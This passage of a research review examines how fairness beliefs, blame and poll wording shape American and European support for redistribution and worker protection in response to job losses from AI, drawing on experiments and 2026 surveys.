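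Both groups that read about benefits thought the decision was fairer than the group that read only about drawbacks. Vague descriptions of the benefits had a larger effect than specific ones, perhaps because people imagined bigger gains than the tables showed. Price mattered most, and people were much more likely to think the decision was fair when the product became 20 to 50 per cent cheaper. Fewer job losses also made it seem fairer and wage cuts made it seem less fair, but wage increases made no difference. The type of product (cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines) made no difference either.

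None of this changed the policies people wanted. All three groups preferred retraining to every other option, including a basic income, job guarantees and a tax on automation. AI companies could make job losses seem fairer by pointing to cheaper products, but on this evidence, doing so would not reduce support for helping the workers.

A British experiment by Karen Jeffrey (2021), which Magistro and colleagues summarise, did change views on policy. Participants who read politicised language emphasising the inequality that automation could cause became more likely to think this inequality would be unfair, which in turn raised their support for redistribution. The comparison group read nothing about automation or job losses, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the bad news. Ladreit's experiment was a stricter test of whether automation itself matters, because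 all her participants read about a layoff.

### Workers who expect to gain from AI

Unlike industrial robots, generative AI affects many workers who expect to benefit from it. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) found that people in Western Europe whose occupations were more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution. They were also less likely to support the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall argues that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to raise their earnings without a matching rise in the risk to their jobs.

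The insurance account predicts this for workers who expect to gain. But people in highly exposed jobs are often well paid, and well-paid people tend to want less redistribution anyway, so a link between occupation and opinion cannot by itself show that AI changed anyone's views. Lall also used experimental data, which is a better test of causation.

Results differ when researchers ask workers what they expect from AI instead of classifying their occupations. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, found that 10 per cent of British workers expected to gain from AI and 24 per cent expected to lose. The two groups supported redistribution to a similar degree but disagreed about education, training and immigration. A simple insurance account would predict more support for redistribution among those who expected to lose. Those who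 expected to gain may have been concerned about other people, or may have doubted that their advantage would last.

Haslberger and colleagues ran an experiment in July 2023 that offers more direct evidence of concern for others. They recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated document. They encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

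People who used AI did not become more afraid for their jobs. They became more positive about AI and less supportive of government limits on it, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers suggest that people saw the technology as good for themselves and disruptive for others, and wanted the government to help those who lost out through no fault of their own.

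If concern for others explains this, people can support redistribution because of AI without fearing it. But the researchers had registered a prediction that using ChatGPT would make people more fearful and more negative, and they developed the explanation about concern for others separately. The participants were also early users, who may have felt unusually safe. People whose employers make them use AI may react differently.

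Okubo and Wagner (2026), in *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, describe an experiment in Japan that may help show whether information about AI's reach affects support for redistribution. They plan to survey about 9,000 people, half of whom read a published estimate of the share of Japanese workers in jobs with high exposure to AI. They will survey the same people again in early 2027 to see whether any effect lasts. The trial runs until March 2027 and has no published results.

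The estimate is about the whole workforce, but it could also change how safe people feel in their own jobs, so an effect would not show which account is right. One of the two main questions is also a problem because it asks about cuts to consumption tax, and the Japanese government announced a temporary cut for food in July 2026. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the other question, which asks about reducing income differences.

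Nearly all the completed studies come from rich democracies. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* registers an experiment in low- and middle-income countries, where smaller welfare states could make redistribution seem either less useful as insurance or more urgent.

### Who gets the blame

People who agree that displaced workers need help can still disagree about who should provide it. Among participants in Ladreit's study who read about a layoff with no stated cause, 84 per cent thought firms should be responsible for helping the workers, more than 70 per cent thought the government should be, and 64 per cent thought the workers themselves should be. Americans can apparently see a worker as blameless for losing her job and still hold her responsible for recovering from the loss. A worker who doesn't retrain might therefore lose some of the sympathy she had at first.

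People blame foreigners for jobs lost to trade more than they blame machines for jobs lost to automation. In a study by Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), which Ladreit summarises, Americans who read that trade had caused job losses strongly favoured protection from imports, while those who read about automation asked for only a little more protection or government support. One reason may be that trade can look like cheating, whereas a machine that replaces a worker breaks no rule. The study also found more opposition to trade with countries that had a record of serious labour abuses.

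Automation may still turn voters against foreigners if they do not know why they lost their jobs. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016 and found that robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties in the areas most exposed to them. Ladreit's results suggest a reason. Participants who said they had previously lost a job to robots or foreign competition supported tariffs and immigration limits more than other participants did, but only when the article gave no cause for the layoffs. When the article gave machines as the cause, the difference disappeared. This comparison covers only part of her sample and relies on people's own accounts of why they lost their jobs.

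How much job loss to AI changes people's views on redistribution may depend largely on whether they can tell that AI caused it. A graduate who never finds a first job may not know that AI is the reason, and politicians can blame someone or something else.

Researchers disagree about whether AI is already pushing voters to the radical right. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* found more support for radical-right parties among workers exposed to AI in 26 European countries, the opposite of Lall's result. It measures exposure by comparing patents with the tasks in each occupation, and its survey data come from 2016 to 2022, when hardly anyone used generative AI at work. Lall's result is probably the better guide to workers who now use these tools, but those workers' views could change if they don't get the higher pay they hope for.

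Some people object to the technology itself. Ladreit cites an experiment by Nicole Wu in which reading about automation raised support for restricting how companies use new technology. Haslberger and colleagues cite one by Aina Gallego and others in which information about the risks raised support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating workers. A voter who wants to keep her job may see redistribution as a poor substitute for it.

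Anger over lost jobs may also not lead people to vote. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, worse news about their own risk made people more likely to say they would not vote, by about 5 points per 100 points of surprise. Researchers in Munich and Vienna found that people who see AI as replacing workers become less satisfied with democracy and take less part in political debates about technology (AlphaGalileo, *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*). Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people.

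### When the displaced are professionals

Earlier automation mostly replaced routine work, but AI can also do some of what lawyers, analysts and programmers do. These workers may get less sympathy than factory workers did. Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare state deservingness in the era of mass higher education*, described pairs of recently unemployed people to 3,916 Americans and asked which of the two should get more government income support. The researchers randomly varied each person's age, gender, family background and education. A university education lowered a person's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points.

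Diessner and colleagues found no evidence that Americans who think anyone can get ahead through study prefer to help graduates, as they might if they blamed other workers for not getting a degree. Participants seem to have cared more about need, since the penalty for graduates was larger among those who thought graduates would find new jobs more easily. The penalty also grew when the researchers told participants that computers and the internet had benefited graduates more than other workers.

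The experiment ran in October 2024 and did not mention AI. Everyone in it had earned the same income before losing their job, so the penalty was not a reaction to higher past pay. A real displaced lawyer would probably have larger savings too, which could make her seem even less needy, but people might give her credit for having paid more tax.

The penalty could shrink if the public came to believe that graduates find it as hard to get work as anyone else. Diessner and colleagues report that people with four-year degrees made up nearly 37 per cent of unemployed Americans at the start of 2026, the highest share on record. This is partly because many more workers now have degrees, and it does not mean that graduates are as likely to be unemployed as people without degrees. But if graduates' job prospects clearly worsened, people who had judged them by need would have a reason to change their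 judgment.

Professionals might also change their own views, since many think they earned their position through exams, long training and hard work. Losing it to software could weaken their belief that merit decides who gets ahead. Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, considers whether threats from AI could split highly educated people politically into winners and losers. Golin and Rauh found signs of such a split before ChatGPT was released. Among the best-paid tenth of workers, those under 40 put their risk of losing their job to automation at nearly 50 per cent, while older workers put it below 30.

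Professionals who lose faith in merit might not want much more redistribution. In the American experiment by Blouin and colleagues, people who lost a lottery set about the same taxes as neutral observers, while winners set lower ones. If professionals react the same way, those who lose their jobs may only defend low taxes less strongly than before.

Professionals who lose work to AI might also keep believing that merit should count and object that the market no longer rewards it. They could then demand protection for their jobs, through licensing rules or limits on AI, instead of the same payment as everyone else. Nobody has yet tested which response is more common among professionals who have lost work to AI.

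## What surveys of 2026 say about inequality and AI wealth

Many of the experiments on luck, effort and job loss took place before AI fortunes became regular news, and some before ChatGPT existed. If they are still a good guide, people who doubt that the rich earned their money are likely to want more done about inequality, and most people are likely to be more willing to help workers who lose their jobs than to take money from people who do well. Polls of Americans from 2026 broadly fit both predictions, but respondents give up nothing by supporting a policy, and small changes in a question's wording can shift the result by several points.

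### Views of inequality since 2019

*Americans' Views of Economic Inequality, Its Causes and Who Should Fix It* (Horowitz and Fry, 2026) compares Pew Research Center surveys from 2019 and 2026. In the 2026 survey of 5,166 adults, conducted between 24 and 30 August, 61 per cent said there is too much economic inequality, the same share as in 2019. The people who gave that answer now want larger changes. The table uses figures from *Pew survey finds most Americans see too much economic inequality* (2026), a local news report on the survey.

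| Answer | Whom the percentage describes | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is too much inequality | All adults | 61% | 61% |
| No amount of inequality is acceptable | Adults who see too much | 29% | 35% |
| The economic system needs a complete rebuild | Adults who see too much | 14% | 24% |
| The economic system needs a complete rebuild | Democrats who see too much | 14% | 25% |
| The economic system needs a complete rebuild | Republicans who see too much | 12% | 17% |
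| The federal government has a lot of responsibility for reducing inequality | Adults who see too much | 66% | 72% |
| Large businesses have a lot of responsibility for reducing inequality | Adults who see too much | 62% | 57% |

Only the top row describes the whole public. About 15 per cent of all adults both see too much inequality and want a complete rebuild (24 per cent of the 61 per cent who see too much), up from about 9 per cent in 2019. International Business Times' *Most Americans Believe Economic Inequality Is A Major Problem* (2026) reported the 24 per cent as a share of "respondents", which makes demand for a rebuild look more than one and a half times as large as it is.

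The rise from 9 to 15 per cent is still substantial. Donald Trump was president during both surveys, so a change of party in the White House cannot explain it. AI might have contributed, but so might rising prices. In a December 2025 poll by the firm Blue Rose Research, 61 per cent of Americans said their life had become less affordable over the past year.

Republicans and Democrats who think there is too much inequality explain it differently. Among these Republicans, 59 per cent said differences in people's life choices contribute a great deal, compared with 28 per cent of the Democrats. The Democrats more often chose the tax system (65 per cent), too little regulation of major corporations (60 per cent) and unequal opportunities at the start of life (54 per cent).

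These percentages also cover only people who see too much inequality, who make up 42 per cent of Republicans and 78 per cent of Democrats. About 25 per cent of all Republicans and 22 per cent of all Democrats therefore both see too much inequality and give life choices a great deal of the blame. The other 58 per cent of Republicans probably attribute inequality to life choices at least as often, but the published percentages leave them out, so the figures do not measure how many Americans blame inequality on people's choices.

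Weiner would call life choices a controllable cause, so his theory predicts that people who cite them will have less sympathy for the poor. The concerned Republicans show that people can cite life choices and still think the gap is too wide. Another 57 per cent of these Republicans wanted major changes short of a rebuild, up from 50 per cent in 2019. Kluegel and Smith found a similar mix of views in 1980.

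Among people who think there is too much inequality and want at least major changes, only 8 per cent of Democrats and 11 per cent of Republicans were very or extremely confident that anyone could change the system effectively.

Other polls also show a stable majority with a partisan split over what to do. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 59 per cent of Americans wanted the federal government to try to reduce the wealth gap and 21 per cent did not. Republicans divided almost evenly, at 38 to 40 per cent, but 67 per cent of them said the rich have too much political power, and 39 per cent said billionaires pay too little tax, compared with 11 per cent who said they pay too much.

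YouGov also found that 52 per cent of Americans called the gap between rich and poor a very big problem. Two months earlier, 47 per cent had given that answer about "economic inequality", according to trend figures from Pew Research Center (2026). The wording may explain the difference. Pew asked about "the gap between the rich and poor" until February 2019, when 51 per cent called it a very big problem. That September it asked about "economic inequality", and 44 per cent did. Much of the apparent fall in concern during 2019 may therefore only reflect the more abstract phrase.

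### Expecting job losses and unequal gains

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States "over the next 20 years". *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71 per cent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in August 2024, and 5 per cent expected more. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 per cent, which fits the evidence that AI has so far hurt people at the start of their careers most.

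Americans worry less about their own families' jobs than about young people's prospects. In March 2026, Blue Rose found that 79 per cent were concerned that AI would leave young people with fewer openings, and 56 per cent that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year. Only 52 per cent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year for any reason. Since that includes losing a job to AI, the figure should be at least 56 per cent. Mentioning AI seems to make people more worried.

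Arntz and colleagues found the same difference between general and personal worry in 2019. If people want redistribution as insurance against their own risks, only personal worry gives them a selfish reason to support it, so support should grow more slowly than the 71 per cent figure suggests.

In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 64 per cent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone. Adults under 30 were the most hopeful, with 45 per cent calling shared gains likely, but they were also more worried than older people about losing work they depend on. Worry was more common in families with incomes under $50,000 (56 per cent) than in richer families (47 per cent), even though better-educated workers are more likely to use AI.

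Someone could predict that AI will mostly benefit skilled programmers and founders and still think those gains are deserved. YouGov's question measures what people expect, and none of the polls described here includes a direct question about how much of an AI founder's wealth is deserved.

Questions about motives come closer to measuring blame. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent of Americans said that AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and 78 per cent said the companies wanted more power for themselves. But 71 per cent also said the companies were trying to advance science and medicine, so at least 49 per cent (78 + 71 − 100) must have said yes to both replacing workers and advancing science. Many people may hold a mixed view of the companies. Some may also have agreed with whatever the pollster suggested, since a majority said yes to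 each of the four motives listed.

Protecting workers ranks near the top of what Americans want the government to do about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten called protecting American workers an extremely or very important priority, and Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to do so. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

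"Protecting workers" can mean retraining them, paying them benefits or stopping companies from replacing them. A truck driver told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving lorries on the motorway day and night. He may want the lorries stopped more than he wants a payment. The poll result is therefore equally consistent with support for redistribution and support for limits on AI. Thirty-nine per cent of those surveyed trusted neither party to handle AI well.

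### The poll behind a headline about wealth

The claim that Americans see AI as a cause of wealth inequality comes largely from Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. The article reports on *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by Blue Rose Research, the firm of the data analyst David Shor, that combines several online surveys. The firm asked 6,265 people about the fairness of the economy on 8 and 9 December 2025, and 6,594 people about jobs and profits on 11 March 2026. It usually offered two statements and asked which was closer to the person's view.

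| Closer to the person's view | Everyone | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| America is rigged for the elite | 64% | 88% | 41% |
| America is mostly fair, and hard work gets people ahead | 26% | 6% | 47% |
| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if this limits tech profits | 58% | 67% | 50% |
| Give tech companies incentives to innovate, even if jobs disappear | 20% | 15% | 24% |
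| Limit AI profits and make companies pay for lost jobs | 55% | 64% | 46% |
| Let tech companies profit as much as the market allows | 24% | 18% | 30% |

None of these questions is about whether AI widens the wealth gap. The closest is about trust in government and technology leaders who say AI will create productivity "that benefits everyone". More people distrusted this statement (56 per cent) than trusted it (36 per cent), but some may distrust the leaders rather than the claim. Gizmodo's headline is a reasonable guess about what people think, and YouGov's 64 per cent supports it, but Blue Rose did not ask people about this.

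The top two rows roughly measure descriptive meritocratic belief. Trump voters were divided on whether hard work gets people ahead, but by two to one they chose help for displaced workers over incentives for tech companies. Believing in merit doesn't seem to stop people from supporting help for workers replaced by machines. The fairness account predicts this support from anyone who thinks the workers are blameless.

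Some of Blue Rose's wording favours one side. The statement about profits combines two claims, that companies "should not be able to make unlimited profits from AI" and that they should pay for the jobs AI eliminates. A respondent who agrees only with the second has to accept both or pick the free-market statement. The statement in favour of innovation mentions that companies would profit while eliminating American jobs, which few people would welcome. Blue Rose also uses its research to test which campaign videos win votes for Democrats, and it reports that populist messages about AI work best. This is a reason for caution about its wording, but not for discarding the results, most of which are too lopsided for wording alone to explain.

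Gizmodo left out the answers that least fit its headline. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from losing jobs to AI, 54 per cent wanted it to create well-paid jobs and 17 per cent wanted it to give people money. Americans also seem more willing to make AI companies pay for the damage than to tax people for being rich. When Blue Rose asked who should pay for a programme to protect workers, 49 per cent chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27 per cent chose a tax on people worth more than $50 million.

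### Half the stock of AI companies

Senator Sanders's bill to move half of large AI companies' stock into a public fund would take far more from owners than a tax on profits. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults conducted from 18 to 29 June, in the weeks after he introduced the bill. Verasight randomly gave respondents one of two versions of a question about legislation requiring the transfer, only one of which named Sanders.

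| | Sanders not named | Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| All adults in favour | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans in favour | 59% | 48% |

The drop was 11 points among Republicans and 5 points overall, so most of the effect of Sanders's name probably came from Republicans. The 5-point drop could be due to chance. Verasight's margin of error is 2.8 points for the full sample, so if half the sample saw each version, the margin for the difference between them is about 5.6 points. The margin for Republicans is wider because there are fewer of them. If they were a third of the sample, it would be about 10 points, and their drop would be only slightly larger than that.

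Verasight's party figures are also hard to reconcile with its total of 69 per cent. When the question did not name Sanders, support was 82 per cent among Democrats, 77 per cent among independents and 59 per cent among Republicans. Those shares can produce that total only if Republicans made up about half of the group, or if people who fit none of the three labels were much less supportive. The total may be right and one of the party figures slightly off.

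Even 59 per cent would be high support among Republicans for giving the public half of an industry, since only 38 per cent of Republicans in YouGov's January poll wanted the government to try to reduce the wealth gap. One explanation is that people who generally dislike redistribution make an exception for AI companies. Verasight found that only 9 per cent of Americans thought the companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public. Another is that people had barely heard of the idea and liked the sound of a fund "owned by the American public". If so, hearing from opponents should reduce support.

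### Policies tested against opposing arguments

CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports the largest attempt to find out. CSAIP, a group that promotes policies to spread the gains from AI, worked with Blue Rose to test 79 policies, including taxes on AI, wage insurance and an American sovereign wealth fund. People read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it, without an undecided option. CSAIP's measure is

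net support = percentage in favour − percentage against

Respondents had to choose for or against each policy, so net support of +40 means 70 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent against, and +15 means 57.5 per cent were in favour.

After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies kept more supporters than opponents, 48 had net support of at least +15, and 12 had more than +40. Policies for the labour market and training had significantly more support than the other three groups (taxes, income support and ownership schemes). CSAIP notes that taxes and ownership schemes rely on the mechanisms people know least. Their lower scores could therefore reflect unfamiliarity as well as dislike.

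Policies that mentioned AI were less popular than the rest. A majority supported 31 of the 48 policies that mentioned it. If CSAIP counted majorities and net support in the same way, 30 of the 31 policies that didn't mention AI had more supporters than opponents. Those 31 were general economic proposals that CSAIP included for comparison, and many may have been popular for years, so mentioning AI did not necessarily lower support. But the comparison gives no sign that mentioning AI makes a policy more popular.

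Reading a one-line argument against a policy is a mild test of support for it. In a real campaign, opponents would repeat their best argument for months, and party leaders would take sides. Verasight's result for Republicans suggests how much a politician's name alone can matter. CSAIP describes the poll as a first reading and warns that popular policies may be too small for the disruption they are meant to address.

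Support for regulating AI has also held up in surveys that presented arguments about regulation or tried to use neutral wording. In summer 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults arguments about five proposals in Congress. Many found the claim that regulation could harm innovation convincing, but majorities in both parties still backed all five. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey that the institute tried to word neutrally. Most Americans still supported penalties for AI companies that cause harm, and several participants complained that the questions favoured the industry. Although the institute had publicly opposed attempts to block state AI laws, slanted wording probably does not explain most of the public's hostility to AI companies.

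### Raising earnings or moving money

The strong scores for training and jobs fit a wider American preference for predistribution. *Americans favor predistributive over redistributive economic policies* (Broska, Kamphorst and Willer, PNAS, 2026) combined 31 waves of national surveys from 2015 to 2024, with 384,248 responses. Policies that raise what people earn, such as a higher minimum wage, had more support than policies that use taxes and transfers.

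Surveys alone can't explain this, because the policies differ in many ways besides their type. A minimum wage is familiar and has no visible cost to taxpayers, while a welfare programme may bring to mind people whom a voter thinks of as lazy. Broska and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,009 Americans in which the policies stayed the same and only the description changed:

- Some people read that a policy would increase earnings for people lower in the income distribution.
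- Some read that it would shift resources from people with higher incomes to people with lower incomes.
- Some read only what the policy would do.

Support was about the same whether a policy was described plainly or as a way to raise earnings. It was lower when the policy was described as moving money from the rich to the poor.

People who thought a policy respected hard work and helped deserving people tended to support it more, which could explain part of the gap in support between the two descriptions. Broska and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It does not prove that these beliefs caused the difference, because the experiment varied the description and not the beliefs. The finding agrees with the spectator experiment by Brunetti and colleagues, in which the poor person's effort mattered more than anything about the entrepreneur.

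People still seem to prefer jobs to payments when they imagine a world with little paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti describes a Blue Rose survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. The most common view was that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems, and even Trump voters preferred broad sharing to private ownership. Yet people preferred a guaranteed job to a universal basic income, and fewer than 30 per cent in any age or voting group welcomed the chance to pursue their interests instead of working.

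In this imaginary world, hardly anyone's effort produces anything, so there is little left for meritocrats to reward. Equal ownership then becomes popular, as we would expect if people accept inequality mainly because they think someone earned it. In the present economy, CSAIP found weaker support for ownership schemes than for labour policies, perhaps because people still think founders and investors earned part of their wealth. Differences in the questions could also explain the contrast, since Ramamurti's account includes no argument against equal ownership.

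Shared ownership is also a form of predistribution, but Broska and colleagues' evidence may not apply to it. The favourable description in their experiment was about earnings, whereas a fund that takes shares from founders and gives the public a claim on them can easily be described as shifting resources from the rich. Politicians who support such a fund might do better to present it as payment for data and public research than as a way to reduce inequality, but none of these studies has tested that.

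### Britain and Switzerland

British polls also find majority support for higher taxes on the very rich. In a Survation poll of more than 2,000 adults for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, which B Heard Media reported in October 2026, 63 per cent wanted higher taxes on people with more than £10 million in assets. Similarly, 62 per cent of Americans in YouGov's January poll said billionaires pay too little tax. In YouGov's *What tax reforms would Britons support?*, a wealth tax came top among the possible changes.

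These British questions are not about AI, so they don't show whether people view AI fortunes differently from other fortunes. Worry about AI is growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, but it is a separate opinion from dislike of great wealth.

The 2021 Swiss vote against higher taxes on capital income was a harder test of public opinion than any of these polls, because voters were deciding on a concrete proposal and would be affected by the result. American support for a fund of AI stock has not been tested in this way.

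### Why polls make support look firmer than it is

Several features of the polls tend to raise reported support. One is asking people whether they agree with a single statement, without offering an alternative. In a Blue Rose survey published by the campaign group Climate Power (2026), 69 per cent agreed and 17 per cent disagreed that a few private tech companies should not decide the future of AI on their own. Hardly anyone would say they want a small group in charge, and some people tend to agree with any statement put to them. When Blue Rose offered two opposing statements about AI profits, the leading one got 55 per cent. The questions covered different subjects, so the 14-point gap does not measure the effect of wording, but survey researchers would expect a difference in this direction.

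Pollsters can also raise or lower a figure by the answers they offer. Three of them asked Americans nearly the same question in 2026, about the speed of AI development:

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose, January | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Excluding people who were not sure raises Blue Rose's figure from 57 to 67 per cent, which is between the other two. Much of the 14-point difference between the January and May figures therefore probably comes from whether people could say they didn't know, rather than from a rise in alarm over those four months.

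In surveys of all 50 states described by the Shorenstein Center, a research centre at Harvard, more than a third of Americans were unsure how far government should regulate AI, and the researchers concluded that views had not settled. Blue Rose's results are an example. When asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18 per cent were optimistic, 39 per cent pessimistic and 29 per cent not sure. When asked about the future development of AI, 44 per cent were optimistic and 41 per cent pessimistic. If opinions were firm, such a small change in the question would not have moved answers from two-to-one pessimism to a nearly even split.

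Undecided respondents can make a large difference to results on policy questions. On AI profits, 55 per cent sided with limits, 24 per cent sided with the market and 21 per cent were not sure, for net support of +31. Net support would be +10 if everyone who was unsure opposed limits, and +52 if they all favoured them. CSAIP's surveys had no undecided option, so their single figures don't show this kind of range.

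Pollsters usually ask about public spending and taxes separately, and people say that they want more spending and also lower taxes on themselves. *What Forms of Redistribution Do Americans Want?* instead studies how people weigh the benefits against the taxes. Dolan (2025) reports in *Americans support economic redistribution when the wealthy pay* that Americans in the study supported redistribution if a small wealthy minority paid or the cost was hidden, but support fell significantly when the cost was visible or widely shared.

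Nearly every proposal in the AI polls puts the cost where it is popular, on companies or the very rich. Blue Rose offered people a tax on AI companies or a tax on multimillionaires, but no option to pay more themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI displaced 5 million workers and the government guaranteed each of them a job at $50,000 a year. The bill would be $250 billion, or nearly $1,000 for every adult in the country. If AI companies could not cover it all, voters would have to decide whether to pay some of it themselves, which none of these polls asked about. The stock fund also has less visible costs, because some Americans' retirement and investment accounts hold shares in the companies that would have to give up half their stock. In Blue Rose's December survey, 38 per cent of Americans said they had such an account.

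Support for redistribution can also fall because people distrust whoever would collect the money. Rodemeier and Sun (2026) estimated how much Americans care about the poor from the choices they made, and calculated the tax rates that this concern implies. Across the political spectrum, these rates were far more progressive than those in any existing political programme. Rodemeier and Sun found that people vote for less because liberals expect the government to misuse the money, while conservatives object to taxation as coercion and a violation of property rights. Voters may therefore choose not to tax wealth they consider undeserved because they don't trust the government to take it.

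Support in a poll is therefore a poor measure of how much people accept inequality. The polls are better evidence of where people place responsibility. Large majorities want the government to protect workers, and pluralities or majorities want AI companies to pay. Far fewer say that the system needs rebuilding, and hardly any of those who want major changes expect them to work. Few people yet choose a candidate based on AI. The issue has gained importance faster than any other in Blue Rose's surveys, but in early 2026 it still ranked 29th out of 39.

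## What could hold a coalition on AI governance together

In polls, large majorities of Americans say they want limits on AI companies and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. To turn those views into law, supporters have to agree on one measure and get it past well-funded opponents. The law then has to survive later elections, budgets and court cases.

### Fairness, or what inequality does to society

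Campaigns for redistribution usually appeal to fairness, arguing that the rich did not earn all their money or that the poor did nothing to deserve poverty. These arguments give someone who thinks an AI founder earned every dollar no reason to want a smaller gap between rich and poor. But that person might still want a smaller gap if they thought inequality leads to crime or makes people trust each other less. Even a selfish millionaire might agree, since crime could affect him too. Economists call these side effects "inequality externalities".

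In *The Consequences of Inequality*, Lobeck and Støstad (2023) surveyed 6,731 Americans about how inequality affects society. About 60 per cent thought it harms society overall, and only 10 to 15 per cent thought it helps. Seventy-four per cent thought it increases crime, and 67 per cent thought it reduces trust. Fifty-two per cent thought it slows economic growth, while 23 per cent thought it speeds growth up.

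Democrats were 15 to 20 points more likely than Republicans to see these harms. The gap between the parties was 30 to 35 points on whether the distribution of income is fair. The poorest were much more likely than others to call the distribution unfair, while rich and poor were about equally likely to think that inequality harms society.

To test whether these beliefs affect policy views, the researchers showed some participants one of four short videos. One was about fairness and covered trends since 1980 in productivity, the median wage and the top 1 per cent's share of income. The other three were about harms and linked inequality to crime, trust or both. The fairness video and the main harms video both raised support for redistribution. The fairness video had the larger effect, but it also made more people angry, and it swayed people on low incomes much more than people on high incomes.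 The harms videos affected all income groups about equally, though the other two had no statistically reliable effect.

The argument from harm therefore seems less divisive, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Lobeck and Støstad note that studies have found correlations between inequality and problems such as crime, but that large-scale proof that inequality causes them is unlikely to appear. A campaign that blamed AI fortunes for future crime would be guessing. It would have a better case about political power, since AI billionaires already spend heavily on political campaigns, and even most Republicans think the rich have too much power in politics.

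American politicians who favour redistribution seldom appeal to harm to society. Støstad, Lobeck and de Meulenaer (2026), in *Universes of Arguments*, used AI language models to classify every floor speech in the US Congress and the Norwegian parliament from 2015 to 2022. In both countries, about half the passages in favour of redistribution appealed to fairness. Harm to society came up in 37 per cent of the Norwegian passages and 13 per cent of the American ones. Even Norway's far-right Progress Party used arguments about harm more often, relative to arguments about fairness, than the Democrats did.

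In Congress, fairness passages were 22 points more likely than harm passages to contain an emotional appeal and 16 points less likely to contain a logical one. They also contained more anger and more attacks on villains. Speakers sought consensus more often in harm passages.

The researchers then had Americans write arguments about fairness and arguments about harm, and collected 32,680 ratings of them. On average the two kinds were about equally convincing. Fairness arguments provoked more outrage, and people without a college degree found them more convincing than harm arguments, while graduates found the two equally convincing. Angrier arguments tended to convince people more, and arguments that attacked a villain tended to convince them less. If the same is true of AI, a speech about lost wages might persuade more people than one attacking Elon Musk.

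Støstad and colleagues suggest that fairness arguments may help to start major reforms but lose force as anger fades, while arguments about shared benefits may help to keep existing policies in place. They note that inequality has risen sharply in the United States since the middle of the twentieth century but has stayed broadly stable in Norway. The two countries differ in many other ways, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the kind of argument mattered. If they are right, a coalition that relied on public anger to pass an AI law would need to defend it a few years later by pointing to its shared benefits.

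### A gap too large even for people who think it was earned

People can also object to the size of a pay gap without changing their minds about merit. In *Political Polarization, Wage Inequality and Preferences for Redistribution*, Hoy, Page and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 9,000 people in Australia, Britain, France, Japan, Sweden and the United States. They told some respondents how much the chief executives of listed companies earn compared with the average full-time worker, told others the ratio between high and low wages in their country, and told a control group neither. Americans thought chief executives should earn 5 times as much as the average worker and guessed that they earned 18 times as much, when the actual figure was 269 times.

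The information had almost no effect on views of taxes and public spending, except among people who placed themselves on the far right on economic policy. In the control group, 26 per cent of them supported policies such as more spending on education for poor children, even if taxes had to rise. Among far-right participants who learned about the wage gap, the share was nearly 16 percentage points higher. The researchers had asked 100 experts to predict the results, and most expected the far right to react least.

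Far-right participants did not become less likely to think that people earn their success. Hoy and colleagues infer that these participants still saw the gap as mostly a result of merit but now thought it was too wide for the government to ignore. This result suggests that some people consider certain sums too large for anyone to deserve, which the spectator experiments could not show because their prizes were only a few dollars.

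The results call for caution because the effect was clearer for spending than for taxes and was small in Sweden. The researchers also grouped their data by country to calculate uncertainty, which can make results look more certain than they are when there are only six countries. They acknowledge that far-right participants may respond more to information of any kind, in which case an opposing message could move them back. The study was about wages, whereas AI founders' gains come mostly from shares.

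### Payments that fit beliefs about merit

A coalition that includes people who believe in merit will find some kinds of help easier to defend than others. In the surveys, Americans preferred raising earnings to moving money from rich to poor, and jobs to payments. The table compares four ways of helping a bookkeeper whose employer has replaced her with software.

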